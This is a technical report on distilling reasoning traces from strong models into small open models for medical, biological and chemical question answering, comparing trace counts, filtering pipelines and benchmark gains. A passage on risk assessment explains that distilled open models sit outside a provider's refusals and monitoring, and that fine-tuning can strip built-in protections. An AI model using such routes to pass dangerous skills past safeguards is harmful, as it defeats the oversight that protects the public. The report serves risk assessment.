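# Reasoning-trace distillation into small open models for medicine, biology and chemistry: how many traces were used and what they gained

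## What reasoning-trace distillation is and why life-science projects matter to risk assessment

Reasoning-trace distillation improves a small language model (the student) by training it on text that a stronger model (the teacher) wrote while working through problems. The student before this training is called the base model. A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the step-by-step text that a model writes before its answer. Language models write one token (a word or part of one) at a time, choosing each token using billions of numerical weights, which training adjusts. Students are nearly always open models, meaning that the developer publishes the weights and anyone can download them, run the model privately and train it further. A "7B" student has seven billion weights, while DeepSeek-R1, a common teacher, has 671 billion.

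From 2024 on, research groups applied the method to medical exam questions, to predicting how cells respond to genetic changes, and to chemical reactions. Their papers usually report the number of traces used and the rise in score, so the papers are evidence on how much of a strong model's text it takes to pass a skill on to a weak one.

### One question, from teacher to student

In this invented example, a researcher sends an exam question to the teacher model, which returns its reasoning and a final choice. The stored record, shortened, looks like this.

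| Part | Text | Role in training |
|---|---|---|
| Question | A 30-year-old woman has heavy periods and has felt tired for three months. Her haemoglobin is low, her red cells are small, and her ferritin, which tracks the body's iron stores, is low. What is the likeliest cause? (A) thalassaemia trait, (B) iron deficiency, (C) vitamin B12 deficiency, (D) chronic kidney disease | The student receives it as a starting point |
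| Trace | Small cells argue against C, since B12 deficiency makes red cells large. Kidney disease usually leaves their size normal. A and B both give small cells, but thalassaemia trait does not lower ferritin. Low ferritin with heavy periods fits iron lost in blood. | The student trains to reproduce it |
| Answer | B | The student trains to reproduce it |

*Large Language Models Are Reasoning Teachers* (Ho, Schmid and Yun, 2022) describes the sequence that many later projects follow. The teacher writes out its reasoning, a filter discards any trace whose final answer doesn't match the answer key, and the student trains on the rest. A verifier is any rule, program or model that decides whether an answer is correct, and this filter is a simple one. Here the teacher chose B and the key has B, so the record stays, but the filter checks only the letter. Ho and colleagues warn that a right answer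 does not guarantee right reasoning, especially on multiple-choice questions, where a blind guess among four options is right one time in four. A trace that wrongly stated that thalassaemia trait lowers ferritin would still pass if it chose B.

The training step itself is supervised fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model to reproduce given example outputs. Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, write the quantity that training minimises as

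$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum \log P_S(r, y \mid x)$$

where $x$ is the question, $r$ the teacher's trace, $y$ the answer, and $P_S$ the probability that the student gives to that exact text. The sum runs over all kept records. In practice the calculation goes token by token. Suppose the student, having read as far as "Small cells argue against", gives the teacher's next token, "C", a probability of 0.1. That token adds about 2.3 to the loss (the natural logarithm of 0.1, with its sign reversed). Training shifts the weights so that the probability rises, and at 0.5 the same token adds only 0.7.

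Reinforcement learning needs no teacher text at all. The model writes its own attempts, and training rewards those that a checker accepts. In the procedure that the Chinese company DeepSeek set out in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the model writes 16 attempts at each question. The algorithm takes each attempt's reward, subtracts the group's average and divides by the group's standard deviation. Say four of 16 attempts at the anaemia question end in B, and a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. The average is then 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right attempt scores about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training makes attempts of the first kind likelier and the others rarer. (DeepSeek also rewarded correct formatting, which this leaves out.)

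This difference matters when counting traces because distillation uses them, while reinforcement learning uses checkable questions and a great deal of computing. Some projects use both methods in sequence, and nobody can tell from a single final score what the traces contributed.

### From 2022 to the 1,000-example model

Ho and colleagues posted their paper in December 2022, and similar papers followed in 2023. Their teacher was a 175-billion-weight version of OpenAI's GPT-3, and their main students had between 0.3 and 6.7 billion weights. On MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, the largest student scored 5% when only prompted to think step by step, 33% after training on one trace per question, and 53% after training on up to 64 different traces per question. But on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the same student scored 57% after training on traces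 and 76% after training on answers alone. *Symbolic Chain-of-Thought Distillation*, from June 2023, extended the approach to students as small as 125 million weights and also found that many traces per question were essential.

Long reasoning traces became sought after when OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, alongside *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). OpenAI had used large-scale reinforcement learning to train the model to reason at length before answering, and its scores rose the longer it reasoned. The company showed users a summary instead of the raw chains of thought, citing user experience, competitive advantage and a wish to monitor the unaltered chains. People who wanted to distill o1 could see its results but had little reasoning text to train on.

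In January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, whose reasoning traces anyone could read, and six student models of 1.5 to 70 billion weights that it had fine-tuned on 800,000 samples. According to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), DeepSeek reported that these students beat its own attempts to train small models directly with reinforcement learning. Guo, Yang and colleagues published a journal version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, in September 2025.

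Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, on 1,000 questions, most of them mathematical, with traces from Google's Gemini Flash Thinking. Training took 26 minutes on 16 GPUs. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, rose from 26.7% to 50.0%. They suggest that the base model had already seen vast amounts of reasoning in its original training, so the examples only activated an ability it had. If so, 1,000 traces are enough for a skill the model already partly has, but may not be enough in a field where it lacks the facts.

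### Sample efficiency and the four counts

Sample efficiency is how much a student's score rises for a given number of kept traces. Both halves of that definition cause trouble.

The gain from distillation has to be measured from the base model's score. Some papers leave that score out, so readers can't tell whether distillation helped or hurt the student. Kajitsuka and colleagues went back to published experiments that had compared teachers only with one another, and added the missing base scores. On five mathematics tests, with students of 0.5 to 32 billion weights, distillation had made the student worse in most configurations. They then picked 15 reasoning tasks on which teachers led students by more than 30 percentage points, and most distilled students improved on those.

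As for the number, papers use "examples" or "samples" for at least four different things. The s1 project happens to report all of them.

| Count | Meaning | In s1 |
|---|---|---|
| Questions screened | Candidates collected before any selection | 59,029 |
| Traces harvested | Everything the teacher wrote | About 59,000 |
| Traces kept | Those left after filtering and used in training | 1,000 |
| Passes | Times the student goes through the kept set | 5 |

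The student model trained on 1,000 traces, seeing each one five times, but those traces were selected from about 59,000 that the teacher wrote. Muennighoff and colleagues also tried training on the full pool. That gave 53.3% on AIME, a 30-question mathematics exam, against 50.0% for the selected 1,000, a difference of one question. A random 1,000 gave 36.7%. In mathematics, a small set did about as well as the full pool only when it was selected from that pool, so anyone repeating the result would need to generate the large pool too. On GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, the random set scored 52.0%, the selected set 57.6% and the full pool 58.1%. The confidence intervals for the differences all included zero, so the experiment cannot settle how much selection matters for science questions.

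Traces kept for training are not always correct, either. An automatic grader accepted only 53.6% of the s1 traces, and the group deliberately left the wrong ones in because they wanted to teach a reasoning process. Trace quality can differ even when the count is the same. When the group collected new traces from DeepSeek-R1 for the same 1,000 questions, the GPQA score rose from 56.6% to 60.6%.

DeepSeek's 800,000 samples are also a mix. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) divides them into about 600,000 reasoning samples and 200,000 non-reasoning ones for writing, role-play and other general tasks. "Non-reasoning" describes the task, so even the writing example that DeepSeek printed, a request for a short poem, has a trace. Each DeepSeek student made two to three passes through the data, or 1.6 to 2.4 million records counting repeats. The 32-billion-weight student scored 62.1%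 on GPQA, about five points above s1, after training on 800 times as many samples as s1 kept. However, the two started from slightly different versions of Qwen2.5, and the test has only 198 questions.

### What the tests ask

Six tests recur in the medical and scientific papers.

- **MedQA** consists of questions in the style of the United States medical licensing exam, usually a short patient history with four possible answers.
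- **MedMCQA** draws on Indian entrance exams for postgraduate medical training, also with four options, and leans more towards plain recall.
- **PubMedQA** pairs a research question with the abstract of a biomedical paper and asks for yes, no or maybe.
- **MedXpertQA**, from 2025, has 4,460 questions at the level of specialist board exams, some of them with images.
- **GPQA** holds graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Most papers use its hardest subset, Diamond, on which experts with doctorates in the relevant field scored 69.7%.
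- **MMLU-Pro** is a harder revision of a general knowledge exam, with up to ten options per question. Its biology and health sections are the relevant ones here.

The biology score on GPQA Diamond is somewhat unreliable because it covers only 19 questions. Using a majority vote, which counts the most frequent of many sampled answers to each question, OpenAI reported 63.2% in biology for its older GPT-4o and 68.4% for o1. That is a gain of one question, from 12 right answers to 13. In chemistry, which has 93 questions, the score rose from 43.0% to 65.6%, or 21 more right answers. A GPQA score therefore mostly measures chemistry and physics, and it gives almost no support to a claim about biology.

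A second worry is contamination, the presence of test questions or close copies in the training data. Muennighoff and colleagues removed questions that shared long runs of words with the test. Their pool still held 348 other GPQA questions, and their selection rule automatically kept those that had passed the earlier filters and that Gemini had answered correctly. These questions come from the same source as the test questions and follow the same style, so they may have helped the student more on this test than on others, even though they are not copies.

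All six tests are also limited by being written exams, which reach only the lower two levels of Miller's pyramid. Medical educators often use this framework, and *Aligning Clinical Needs and AI Capabilities* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2026) adopts it for language models. Its levels rise from "knows" (recalling facts) through "knows how" (applying them to a problem) and "shows how" (performing in a simulation) to "does" (performing in practice). Format also matters. *Demystifying Scientific Problem-Solving in LLMs by Probing Knowledge and Reasoning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that models' scores on some science tests with free-form answers do not closely follow their scores on GPQA-like multiple choice.

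### Why risk assessors look at these fields

Risk assessors at AI companies, government institutes and independent organisations estimate whether a model could help someone do serious harm, for instance with a biological or chemical weapon. Distillation complicates their work. A company that serves a strong model can refuse requests, watch for suspicious use, close accounts and hide reasoning traces, but it has none of these controls over a small distilled model on somebody else's computer. DeepSeek acknowledges in its ethics statement that further fine-tuning of a public model can undo its built-in protections.

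The number of traces matters because it affects how easily someone could pass on a dangerous skill. If it took millions of traces, collecting them would be expensive and the provider would have a fair chance of noticing. A thousand could go unnoticed in ordinary traffic. Plotting a student model's score on a hazardous task against the number of traces it had trained on would show directly how many are needed, but such results are rarely published. That is not surprising, since a group would have to build the dangerous model to draw the curve, and the curve would tell others how much data to collect.

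This report uses medicine, biology and chemistry as proxies for the missing measurements. These fields share some of their science with the hazardous skills, and the groups working in them publish their trace counts and scores, often with the data and model weights. Trace counts vary most in medicine, from a few hundred examples to millions. Laboratory biology and chemistry are closer to what risk assessors worry about, but they have fewer projects, and those projects cover narrower tasks.

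## How medical reasoning traces are produced, checked and selected

Medical projects start from exam questions that already have an answer key, and most use the same two sets, MedMCQA (182,822 training questions) and MedQA (10,178). *m1* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used both and added about 3,000 questions from two smaller sets. *HuatuoGPT-o1, Towards Medical Complex Reasoning with LLMs* (Chen, Cai and colleagues, 2024) took 192,000 questions from the same pair, and *ReasonMed* (Sun, Qian and colleagues, 2025) also used both. More than 93% of the m1 and ReasonMed questions come from MedMCQA, which leans towards plain recall. A group that reports 370,000 traces therefore draws on the same pool of exam questions as a group that reports 1,000, but it generates more traces per question with its teacher models and discards a smaller share of them.

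### The m1 funnel

The m1 models apply the s1 recipe to medicine, with Qwen2.5 students of 7 and 32 billion parameters. Huang and colleagues first gave every question to the two base models and dropped it if either answered correctly. DeepSeek-R1 then wrote a trace for each remaining question from a prompt that included the answer options but not the correct answer. Huang and colleagues kept only the traces that reached the correct answer, removed duplicates and any that overlapped with the test sets, and sampled 1,000 of the rest for balance across medical topics.

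| Stage | Left | Lost at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Questions collected | 196,157 | |
| Neither Qwen2.5 model answered correctly | 37,816 | 80.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 answered correctly | 23,504 | 37.8% |
| Duplicates and test overlaps removed | 23,493 | 0.05% |
| Balanced sample | 1,000 | 95.7% |

The first filter takes little compute because small open models answer each question only once, but it is crude. If two models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 44% of the time, so the filter discards many questions that neither model can solve except by luck. It also tends to keep questions with a wrong answer key, because a model that gives the true answer is marked incorrect. The next stage probably removed many of these, since DeepSeek-R1's answers would not have matched the key either.

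The second filter keeps only the questions that the teacher, DeepSeek-R1, answered correctly. DeepSeek-R1 matched the key on 78% of the surviving MedQA questions, 61% of those from MedMCQA and only 39 of 116 from PubMedQA. The student gets no training traces for the 14,312 questions that the teacher got wrong.

For the last step, Huang and colleagues labelled each question with a term from Medical Subject Headings, the vocabulary that librarians use to index medical papers. They picked a label, then a source dataset, then a question, and repeated this until they had 1,000 questions. Labels such as "diagnosis", "surgery" and "radiotherapy" describe the kind of question more than the hospital department. This sampling favoured rare topics. It kept 10 of the 1,928 diagnosis questions, 17 of the 28 on radiotherapy and both of the veterinary ones. MedMCQA's share of the questions fell from 92%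 to 58%.

This selection had a modest effect. The 7B student averaged 54.8% over ten medical tests when trained with 1,000 random traces, 55.0% with 1,000 hard ones, and 56.6% with the fully balanced set. But in the paper's main comparison, the student trained on the balanced set scores 57.8%. If both results come from the same recipe, a change of settings or a second training run moved the score by 1.2 points, two-thirds of the 1.8-point gain over random traces that is credited to selection.

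m1 harvested about 38,000 traces and kept 1,000. It could probably have harvested far fewer, because the labels describe the question. A group that wanted only 1,000 traces could balance the questions first and then ask DeepSeek-R1 about roughly 1,600 of them, expecting 62% to pass.

### HuatuoGPT-o1's search for an accepted answer

HuatuoGPT-o1 predates DeepSeek-R1, so Chen and colleagues had to make long traces out of GPT-4o, which does not normally write them.

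To make the questions harder to guess, they first dropped those that three small models all answered correctly, along with short questions and those without a single clear answer. GPT-4o then rewrote each remaining question without its options and paired it with a short standard answer. About 40,000 of the original 192,000 questions remained. They used half to produce traces through a search and half for reinforcement learning.

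1. GPT-4o writes a trace and a conclusion.
2. A separate call to GPT-4o, acting as the verifier, compares the conclusion with the standard answer and returns "true" or "false".
3. After a "false", the program picks one of four instructions at random. GPT-4o must go back to an earlier step (backtracking), try a new path, verify its current reasoning, or correct it.
4. If three such rounds fail, the search restarts from nothing. After three failed searches the question is dropped.
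5. After a "true", GPT-4o rewrites all the attempts, including the wrong ones, as a single flowing monologue with words like "hmm" and "wait". It then writes a formal reply based on the conclusion.

One search can therefore produce up to four answers, and a question can receive up to twelve, of which only one needs to be correct. GPT-4o never sees the right answer during the search, but in the retry prompts it is told that a reviewer has found its conclusion false and that its own check must agree. In the merged trace, this outside correction appears as a change of mind. The student model is trained to reproduce such changes, though in use it has no verifier to prompt them.

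A language model has to check the answers because medicine has many names for the same thing. An exact-match program would reject "heart attack" if the answer key had "myocardial infarction". Chen and colleagues checked 200 verdicts by hand and found that GPT-4o was right 96.5% of the time on the search data, compared with 70.5% for exact matching. The 3.5% error rate understates the problem because each retry is another chance for a wrong answer to be accepted.

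### Tying traces to facts

Even after this search, a trace can reach the wrong conclusion. *MedReason* (Wu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a trace from the HuatuoGPT-o1 data about acute respiratory distress syndrome, a form of lung failure. The question asks for a common treatment that research has not shown to work. The standard answer is inhaled nitric oxide, but the trace ends with early steroids. Either the verifier accepted the wrong answer or the merging step changed the conclusion.

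Wu and colleagues guide the teacher with a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between things, such as a disease and its symptoms. GPT-4o picks out the medical terms in a question and its correct answer, and matches them to entries in an existing graph, PrimeKG. A search then finds the shortest chains of links between the two sets of terms, and GPT-4o keeps the three most relevant chains for each pair. In one example, the chain runs from "difficulty walking" through "ataxia", a loss of coordination, to "medulloblastoma", a brain tumour. GPT-4o then writes the trace using the question, the answer and the chains.

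GPT-4o checks each trace by answering the question again using only what the trace contains, and the group discards the trace if that answer is wrong. The group started with 55,000 question-answer pairs and dropped 18% because the question or answer had no usable term, for example when the answer was only a number. Of the 45,000 traces written, 32,682 (73%) passed the check.

The graph supplies real links, but the search only looks for chains that end at the right answer. Ataxia has many causes besides medulloblastoma, and the chain does not explain why the others fit this patient less well. A diagnosis usually depends on that comparison, which GPT-4o has to make from its own knowledge. Even so, Wu and colleagues report that physicians from seven specialties rated MedReason's reasoning above that of the HuatuoGPT-o1 data.

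Ferrazzi, Soroa and Agerri (2025), in *Multilingual Medical Reasoning for Question Answering with Large Language Models*, used Wikipedia instead. They translated MedQA and MedMCQA into Italian and Spanish and collected the medical articles that exist in English, Italian and Spanish, about 8,500 per language, compared with over 29,000 in English alone. For each question, they retrieved the five passages closest in meaning to the question and its options, and the open model Qwen3-32B condensed them. The same model then wrote the trace from a prompt containing the passages, the question, the options and the correct answer.

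The final set has about 533,000 traces, but they cover only some 178,000 distinct questions, most of which appear in three languages. The group fine-tuned on far fewer traces, though the paper gives two different figures, 34,293 across the three languages in its description of the training and 102,000 in a table comparing the project with others.

This project also measured how much the retrieved facts helped. The group fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and averaged its scores on three tests, each in three languages. The average was 51.6% after training on answers alone, 54.3% using traces written without Wikipedia, and 56.7% using traces written with it. The reasoning thus added 2.7 points and the retrieved facts another 2.4. Retrieval raised seven of the nine scores and lowered two. The group ran this comparison on only one student model.

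Textbooks are a third source. Kim, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Small language models learn enhanced reasoning skills from medical textbooks*, extracted reasoning paths from 18 medical textbooks to train models called Meerkat. The 441,000 training examples also include other medical instructions and replies, so that total is not a trace count.

### Nine traces per question

Sun and colleagues let the teacher models write freely, then checked the facts. The three teachers were Qwen2.5-72B, HuatuoGPT-o1-70B and a 70B Llama model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, so two of the three were products of distillation. Each teacher wrote three traces for each of 194,925 questions, at different temperatures (a setting that controls how random the choice of each token is), for a total of about 1.75 million traces.

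Qwen2.5-72B then verified the traces, with the answer key in its prompt. It judged whether each trace identified the important clinical facts, weighed every option, reasoned logically to the right answer and was medically accurate. This is a much stricter test than m1's comparison of answer letters, although Qwen2.5-72B had written some of the traces it was judging. About 1.29 million traces passed and 26% failed. The next step depended on how many of each question's nine traces passed.

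| Traces that passed | What happened |
|---|---|
| Five to nine | Qwen2.5-72B picked the best two |
| Two to four | Qwen2.5-72B picked the best two, and GPT-4o-mini rewrote them using the verifier's notes on the failed traces |
| None or one | OpenAI's o1 wrote the reasoning |

The final set holds 370,000 traces, down from 1.29 million. Most of the drop comes from keeping two traces per question, which would leave at most 390,000. A question whose nine traces were all sound still lost seven of them. The final set also includes traces that were not among the 1.29 million, because GPT-4o-mini rewrote some and o1 wrote others from scratch.

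Sun and colleagues tested the rewriting on 1,000 examples. GPT-4o scored them at 7.37 out of 10 before rewriting and 8.17 after, and no doctor took part in the comparison. Some of the gain may reflect longer text, because the rewriting prompt specifies an exceptionally comprehensive explanation and the scoring prompt lists completeness among its criteria.

### Traces written with the answer in view

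The teacher writes an answer-visible trace after being shown the correct answer. MedReason and the Wikipedia project use only these traces, and ReasonMed uses the answer when it repairs traces for questions of medium difficulty.

| Project | What the teacher had seen of the answer | Traces written | Traces that passed the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| m1, Huang and colleagues | Nothing | 37,816 | 23,504 (62%) |
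| HuatuoGPT-o1, Chen and colleagues | Only that its earlier conclusions were wrong | Up to 12 answers per question | About 20,000 |
| ReasonMed, Sun and colleagues | Nothing at first, the answer during repairs | 1.75 million | 1.29 million (74%) |
| MedReason, Wu and colleagues | The answer | 45,000 | 32,682 (73%) |
| Wikipedia traces, Ferrazzi and colleagues | The answer | Not given | About 533,000 (over 95%) |

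The pass rates are not directly comparable, because m1 kept only questions that two other models had answered incorrectly, while the Wikipedia project kept nearly all of its questions. But showing the teacher the answer clearly increases the yield of usable traces, because the teacher can then write one even for questions it would otherwise get wrong.

Showing the teacher the correct answer gives it information from the exam writers that it may not have had. In the notation of the training loss, a blind teacher draws its trace from $P_T(r \mid x)$ and an answer-visible teacher draws it from $P_T(r \mid x, y)$. The student trains on both in the same way. Any rise in its score combines the teacher's skill with the exam writers' knowledge. However, the label seems to help little without the reasoning. Chen and colleagues found that fine-tuning an 8B student on the exam answers alone barely improved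 it.

A teacher that is shown the answer may write a justification backwards from it. Suppose the key to the anaemia question in the previous section wrongly had (A), thalassaemia trait. A teacher not shown the key would answer (B) and fail the check, and the record would be discarded. A teacher told that the answer is (A) has to argue for it, and may well write, wrongly, that thalassaemia trait lowers ferritin. That trace ends in (A) and passes, because the check now tests only whether the teacher copied the letter it was given.

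Even when the answer key is correct, the teacher can write "this finding settles it" because it has already been given the answer, and the student learns to write the same sentence about patients whose answers it has not been given. Ferrazzi and colleagues tried to limit this by prompting the teacher to explore several possibilities before concluding. They warn that readers should not take the traces as faithful accounts of how a model decides, and that filtering traces by their final answer may bias the set.

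MedReason's traces, written by a model that could see the answer, raised Llama-3.1-8B's scores by an average of 5.4 points over eight tests, compared with 4.1 for the HuatuoGPT-o1 traces. But MedReason also had about 13,000 more traces and used the knowledge graph to generate them, so these scores can't establish how much harm showing the answer does.

### Selecting from the opening tokens

m1 and ReasonMed both relied on other language models to pick their final sets, and those models had to process whole traces or label every question. Jin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Quality Emerges Early*, tested whether the first part of a trace is enough. Their method, TEMP, picked 1,000 of the 23,493 traces that m1 had left after its checks.

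TEMP first drops the easier group of questions from each source. It estimates difficulty from the student's loss on the first 100 tokens of each DeepSeek-R1 trace, because a trace usually opens by restating the problem, which takes about 95 tokens in this dataset. The loss is computed on a copy of the student with enough random noise added to its weights to double or triple the loss. Without noise, the loss is low for easy and hard questions alike, and the noise raises it most on the hard ones. Jin and colleagues found that this measure tracked difficulty ratings from a Gemini model better than trace length did.

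TEMP then selects for variety among the remaining traces. It computes the loss on each trace's first 1,000 tokens for several more copies of the student, each with its weights moved further in the direction of fine-tuning. It then clusters traces whose losses change in a similar way across the copies. Jin and colleagues prove, under assumptions about how smoothly the loss changes, that traces in the same cluster also pull the student's weights in similar directions. Training on many of them would therefore be partly redundant, so TEMP takes the four from each cluster whose loss rises most.

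On ten medical tests, 1,000 traces chosen this way beat the next-best selection method by up to 1.1 points with Qwen2.5-7B and 1.7 points with Llama-3.1-8B. The Qwen student averaged 57.7%, compared with 54.1% when every component of the method was removed. But Huang and colleagues reported 57.8% for the same student on their own 1,000 traces, so the advantage over m1's selection appears only when Jin and colleagues run both methods themselves.

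The abstract reports the 1.7 points alongside a 91% saving in tokens, but that saving is for a set of mathematics traces. On the medical data, TEMP processed about a third as many tokens as the methods it was compared with. Most m1 traces are only around 1,000 tokens long, so the first 1,000 tokens cover nearly all of a typical trace, and the saving comes largely from dropping easy questions after 100 tokens.

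In this form, TEMP can shrink a large collection of traces, but the full collection must still be generated first. DeepSeek-R1 had already written every trace in full, and m1's filters had already checked the answers. To find the direction of fine-tuning, TEMP also needs a student already trained on the larger set. For the main medical result, that student had made five passes through all 23,493 traces. Students trained less thoroughly still gave reasonable results, but accuracy fell when training was far too short.

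## Medical question answering: what the projects with 500 to 40,000 examples gained

Three groups reported gains from long medical reasoning within about a month of each other. Chen and colleagues released HuatuoGPT-o1 in December 2024. Weeks later, Huang, Geng and colleagues (2025), a different group from the one behind m1, trained larger students on 500 traces from OpenAI's o1 in *O1 Replication Journey*. In *MedS3*, Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2025) had an 8B model search for its own traces, without a stronger teacher. Wu and colleagues released the MedReason set in April 2025.

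| Project | Teacher | Students | Traces kept | Comparison that helps isolate the traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuatuoGPT-o1, Chen and colleagues | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1, 8B and 70B | 20,000 | Training on answers, short replies or short reasoning |
| O1 Replication Journey, Huang, Geng and colleagues | o1 and o1-preview | Qwen2.5, 32B and 72B; Llama-3.1, 70B | 500 | Training on short GPT-4o reasoning |
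| MedS3, Jiang and colleagues | The student itself | Llama-3.1, 8B | 24,441 | The same student before training |
| MedReason, Wu and colleagues | GPT-4o with a knowledge graph | Llama-3.1, 8B; Mistral, 7B; and others | 32,682 | Training on the HuatuoGPT-o1 traces |

### HuatuoGPT-o1: 20,000 traces, then reinforcement learning

Each HuatuoGPT-o1 student trained on the 20,000 traces for three epochs, then on 20,000 further questions with reinforcement learning. GPT-4o judged each reply, and the reward was 1 for a right answer, 0.1 for a wrong one, and 0 if the reply had no reasoning before the answer. This gave the student a small incentive to reason even when its answer was wrong.

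Chen and colleagues describe this as a 40,000-question project, but they also mixed in 4,000 questions in their original multiple-choice form and 5,000 general questions from MMLU-Pro. Although the general questions came from outside the medical tracks, they share a source and style with two of the seven tests the group used to evaluate the 8B student.

| Test | Base model | After traces | After reinforcement learning |
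|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 58.7 | 69.0 | 72.6 |
| MedMCQA | 56.0 | 57.9 | 60.4 |
| PubMedQA | 75.2 | 77.7 | 79.2 |
| MMLU-Pro, health | 52.7 | 53.5 | 58.7 |
| MMLU-Pro, biology | 64.6 | 66.1 | 68.2 |
| GPQA, genetics | 33.8 | 41.2 | 48.8 |
| GPQA, molecular biology | 46.8 | 53.5 | 59.7 |
| Average | 55.4 | 59.8 | 63.9 |

Training on the traces accounts for 4.4 of the 8.5 points and reinforcement learning for the other 4.1. A third of the gain from traces comes from MedQA alone, while MedMCQA, which depends heavily on recall, rose by only 1.9 points at that stage. We would expect this pattern if the traces improved how the student works through a case but taught it few new facts.

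The student's encouraging gains in genetics and molecular biology rest on very few GPQA questions. Chen and colleagues ran the questions five times and averaged the results for this reason. Nearly all the genetics scores in their table are multiples of 1.25 points, which fits 16 questions asked five times each, and the molecular biology scores fit 62. On those counts, the student's 15-point rise in genetics is two or three more right answers, and its 12.9-point rise in molecular biology is eight. Repeating the run reduces the effect of luck in the student's sampling, but 16 questions are still too few to represent genetics.

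The biology track of MMLU-Pro has far more questions, and there the traces added 1.5 points and the whole procedure added 3.6. Google's Gemma2-9B (74.9%) and Qwen2.5-7B (70.2%), two models of similar size that had not gone through the procedure, both scored higher than the finished student.

The group also fine-tuned the 8B student on different versions of the training text to see which part of it produced the gains. The figures here are averages of five scores, one of which combines the two MMLU-Pro tracks and another the two GPQA tracks.

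| Text the student trained on | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 58.4 | |
| The correct option only | 58.2 | |
| GPT-4o's final reply, without the trace | 61.2 | 62.2 |
| GPT-4o's first short attempt | 61.0 | 63.6 |
| The long trace and the final reply | 63.0 | 66.6 |

Training on the final replies alone, with no trace in front of them, raised the average by 2.7 points. Adding the long trace brought another 1.8. So more than half of what fine-tuning achieved came from a few sentences of explanation by GPT-4o, and the thousands of backtracking monologues were responsible for the smaller part. (The replies do owe something to the traces, because GPT-4o wrote each reply from the conclusion of its search.)

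The long traces helped more once reinforcement learning began. Student models trained to write them gained 3.6 points from it, against 1.1 for those trained only to give answers. Chen and colleagues suggest that longer attempts, averaging 712 tokens instead of 82, give the model more varied reasoning to learn from. After both stages, the models trained with traces scored 4.3 points higher than those trained without them. A group that used the 20,000 traces but skipped reinforcement learning would get less than half of that gain.

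The 70B student gained much less. Training on the traces raised its average from 70.3% to 71.0%, though its MedMCQA score fell by 2.4 points and its biology score by 1.0. Reinforcement learning then raised the average to 73.4%. GPT-4o's reasoning probably helped less because the student already scored close to GPT-4o on these exams.

### O1 Replication Journey: 500 traces from o1

Huang, Geng and colleagues took 350 questions from the MedQA training set and 150 from the JAMA Clinical Challenge, a series of difficult real cases in the JAMA medical journals. They dropped cases that needed only a short thought process. OpenAI hid o1's actual reasoning, so the group made two substitutes for it. LongStep consists of the worked solutions that o1 shows to users, with an average length of 729. For LongMonolog, o1-preview expanded its own summarised thoughts into an inner monologue with self-corrections,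 with an average length of 1,223.

The tests used the 1,273 MedQA questions, 308 questions from the study site Medbullets, and 646 other JAMA cases chosen so that o1-mini would fail half of them. The scores below are averages weighted by the number of questions in each set.

| Condition | Qwen2.5, 72B | Llama-3.1, 70B | Qwen2.5, 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, answering directly | 65.8 | 71.4 | 64.2 |
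| Base model, prompted to reason step by step | 69.1 | 73.6 | 65.9 |
| Fine-tuned on short GPT-4o reasoning | 70.9 | 74.5 | 67.1 |
| Fine-tuned on o1's worked solutions | 75.5 | 76.6 | 70.1 |
| Fine-tuned on the expanded monologues | 77.2 | 77.4 | 70.2 |

The headline gain of "6%–11%" is the difference between the top and bottom rows of the table, and part of it needs no training. Asking the base model to reason step by step added between 1.7 and 3.3 points. Short reasoning added a little more. Long traces beat short reasoning by 6.2 points on the 72B student, 2.9 on the Llama student and 3.1 on the 32B student, so they account for about half of each total gain.

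Even that half can't be attributed to length alone, because the teacher changed too. The short reasoning came from GPT-4o, which scored 81.8% on these tests when prompted to reason, and the long traces came from the o1 family, where o1-preview scored 88.0%. Comparing the two sets from o1 is a better test of length. The monologues are about two-thirds longer than the worked solutions, and their gain over the solutions was 1.7 points for the 72B student, 0.8 for Llama and 0.2 for the 32B. On the JAMA cases the 32B student did worse with the monologues (53.7%) than with the solutions (56.3%). After reading its output, Huang, Geng and colleagues concluded that extra reflection sometimes led a weaker model into errors when it lacked the necessary medical knowledge.

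Majority voting over repeated answers did not raise the base model to the level of the student trained on 500 monologue traces. The group tested this on MedQA with the 72B model, using 4, 8, 16 and 32 answers. Voting raised the prompted base model from 79.6% to a peak of 80.4%. The student scored 86.5% with a single answer, and voting added another 1.5 points.

HuatuoGPT-o1 and the project by Huang, Geng and colleagues both trained Llama-3.1-70B and tested it on MedQA. The two groups measured nearly the same starting score, 78.2% and 78.4%. Huang and Geng's model scored 86.5% after training on 500 traces from o1. HuatuoGPT-o1 scored 80.3% after training on 20,000 traces from GPT-4o, and 83.3% after reinforcement learning. The stronger teacher seems to have mattered much more than having forty times as many traces. However, Huang and Geng's group got 83.1% from the model before fine-tuning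 just by prompting it to reason, so some of the difference may come from how each group asked the questions.

This project is weak evidence about small students, since the smallest model it trained had 32 billion weights. The group trained only models that already did better when told to reason, which excluded the small ones. Prompting Qwen2.5-7B to work step by step lowered its average from 51.2% to 49.6%, and a 7B InternLM model dropped from 45.8% to 42.5%.

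Jiang and colleagues later ran part of the missing experiment. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on about 2,000 examples released by the O1 Journey group, and compared the result with the same model after reinforcement learning and after their own search method. Distillation was the most data-efficient of the three on exam questions, but it generalised worse to clinical tasks such as choosing a diagnosis from a patient's record. However, their learning rate was fifty times lower than the original project's, and their batch size of 128 gives only about 16 updates per pass through 2,000 examples, so the distilled model may have learned less from the traces than it could have.

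### MedReason: a different set of traces for the same students

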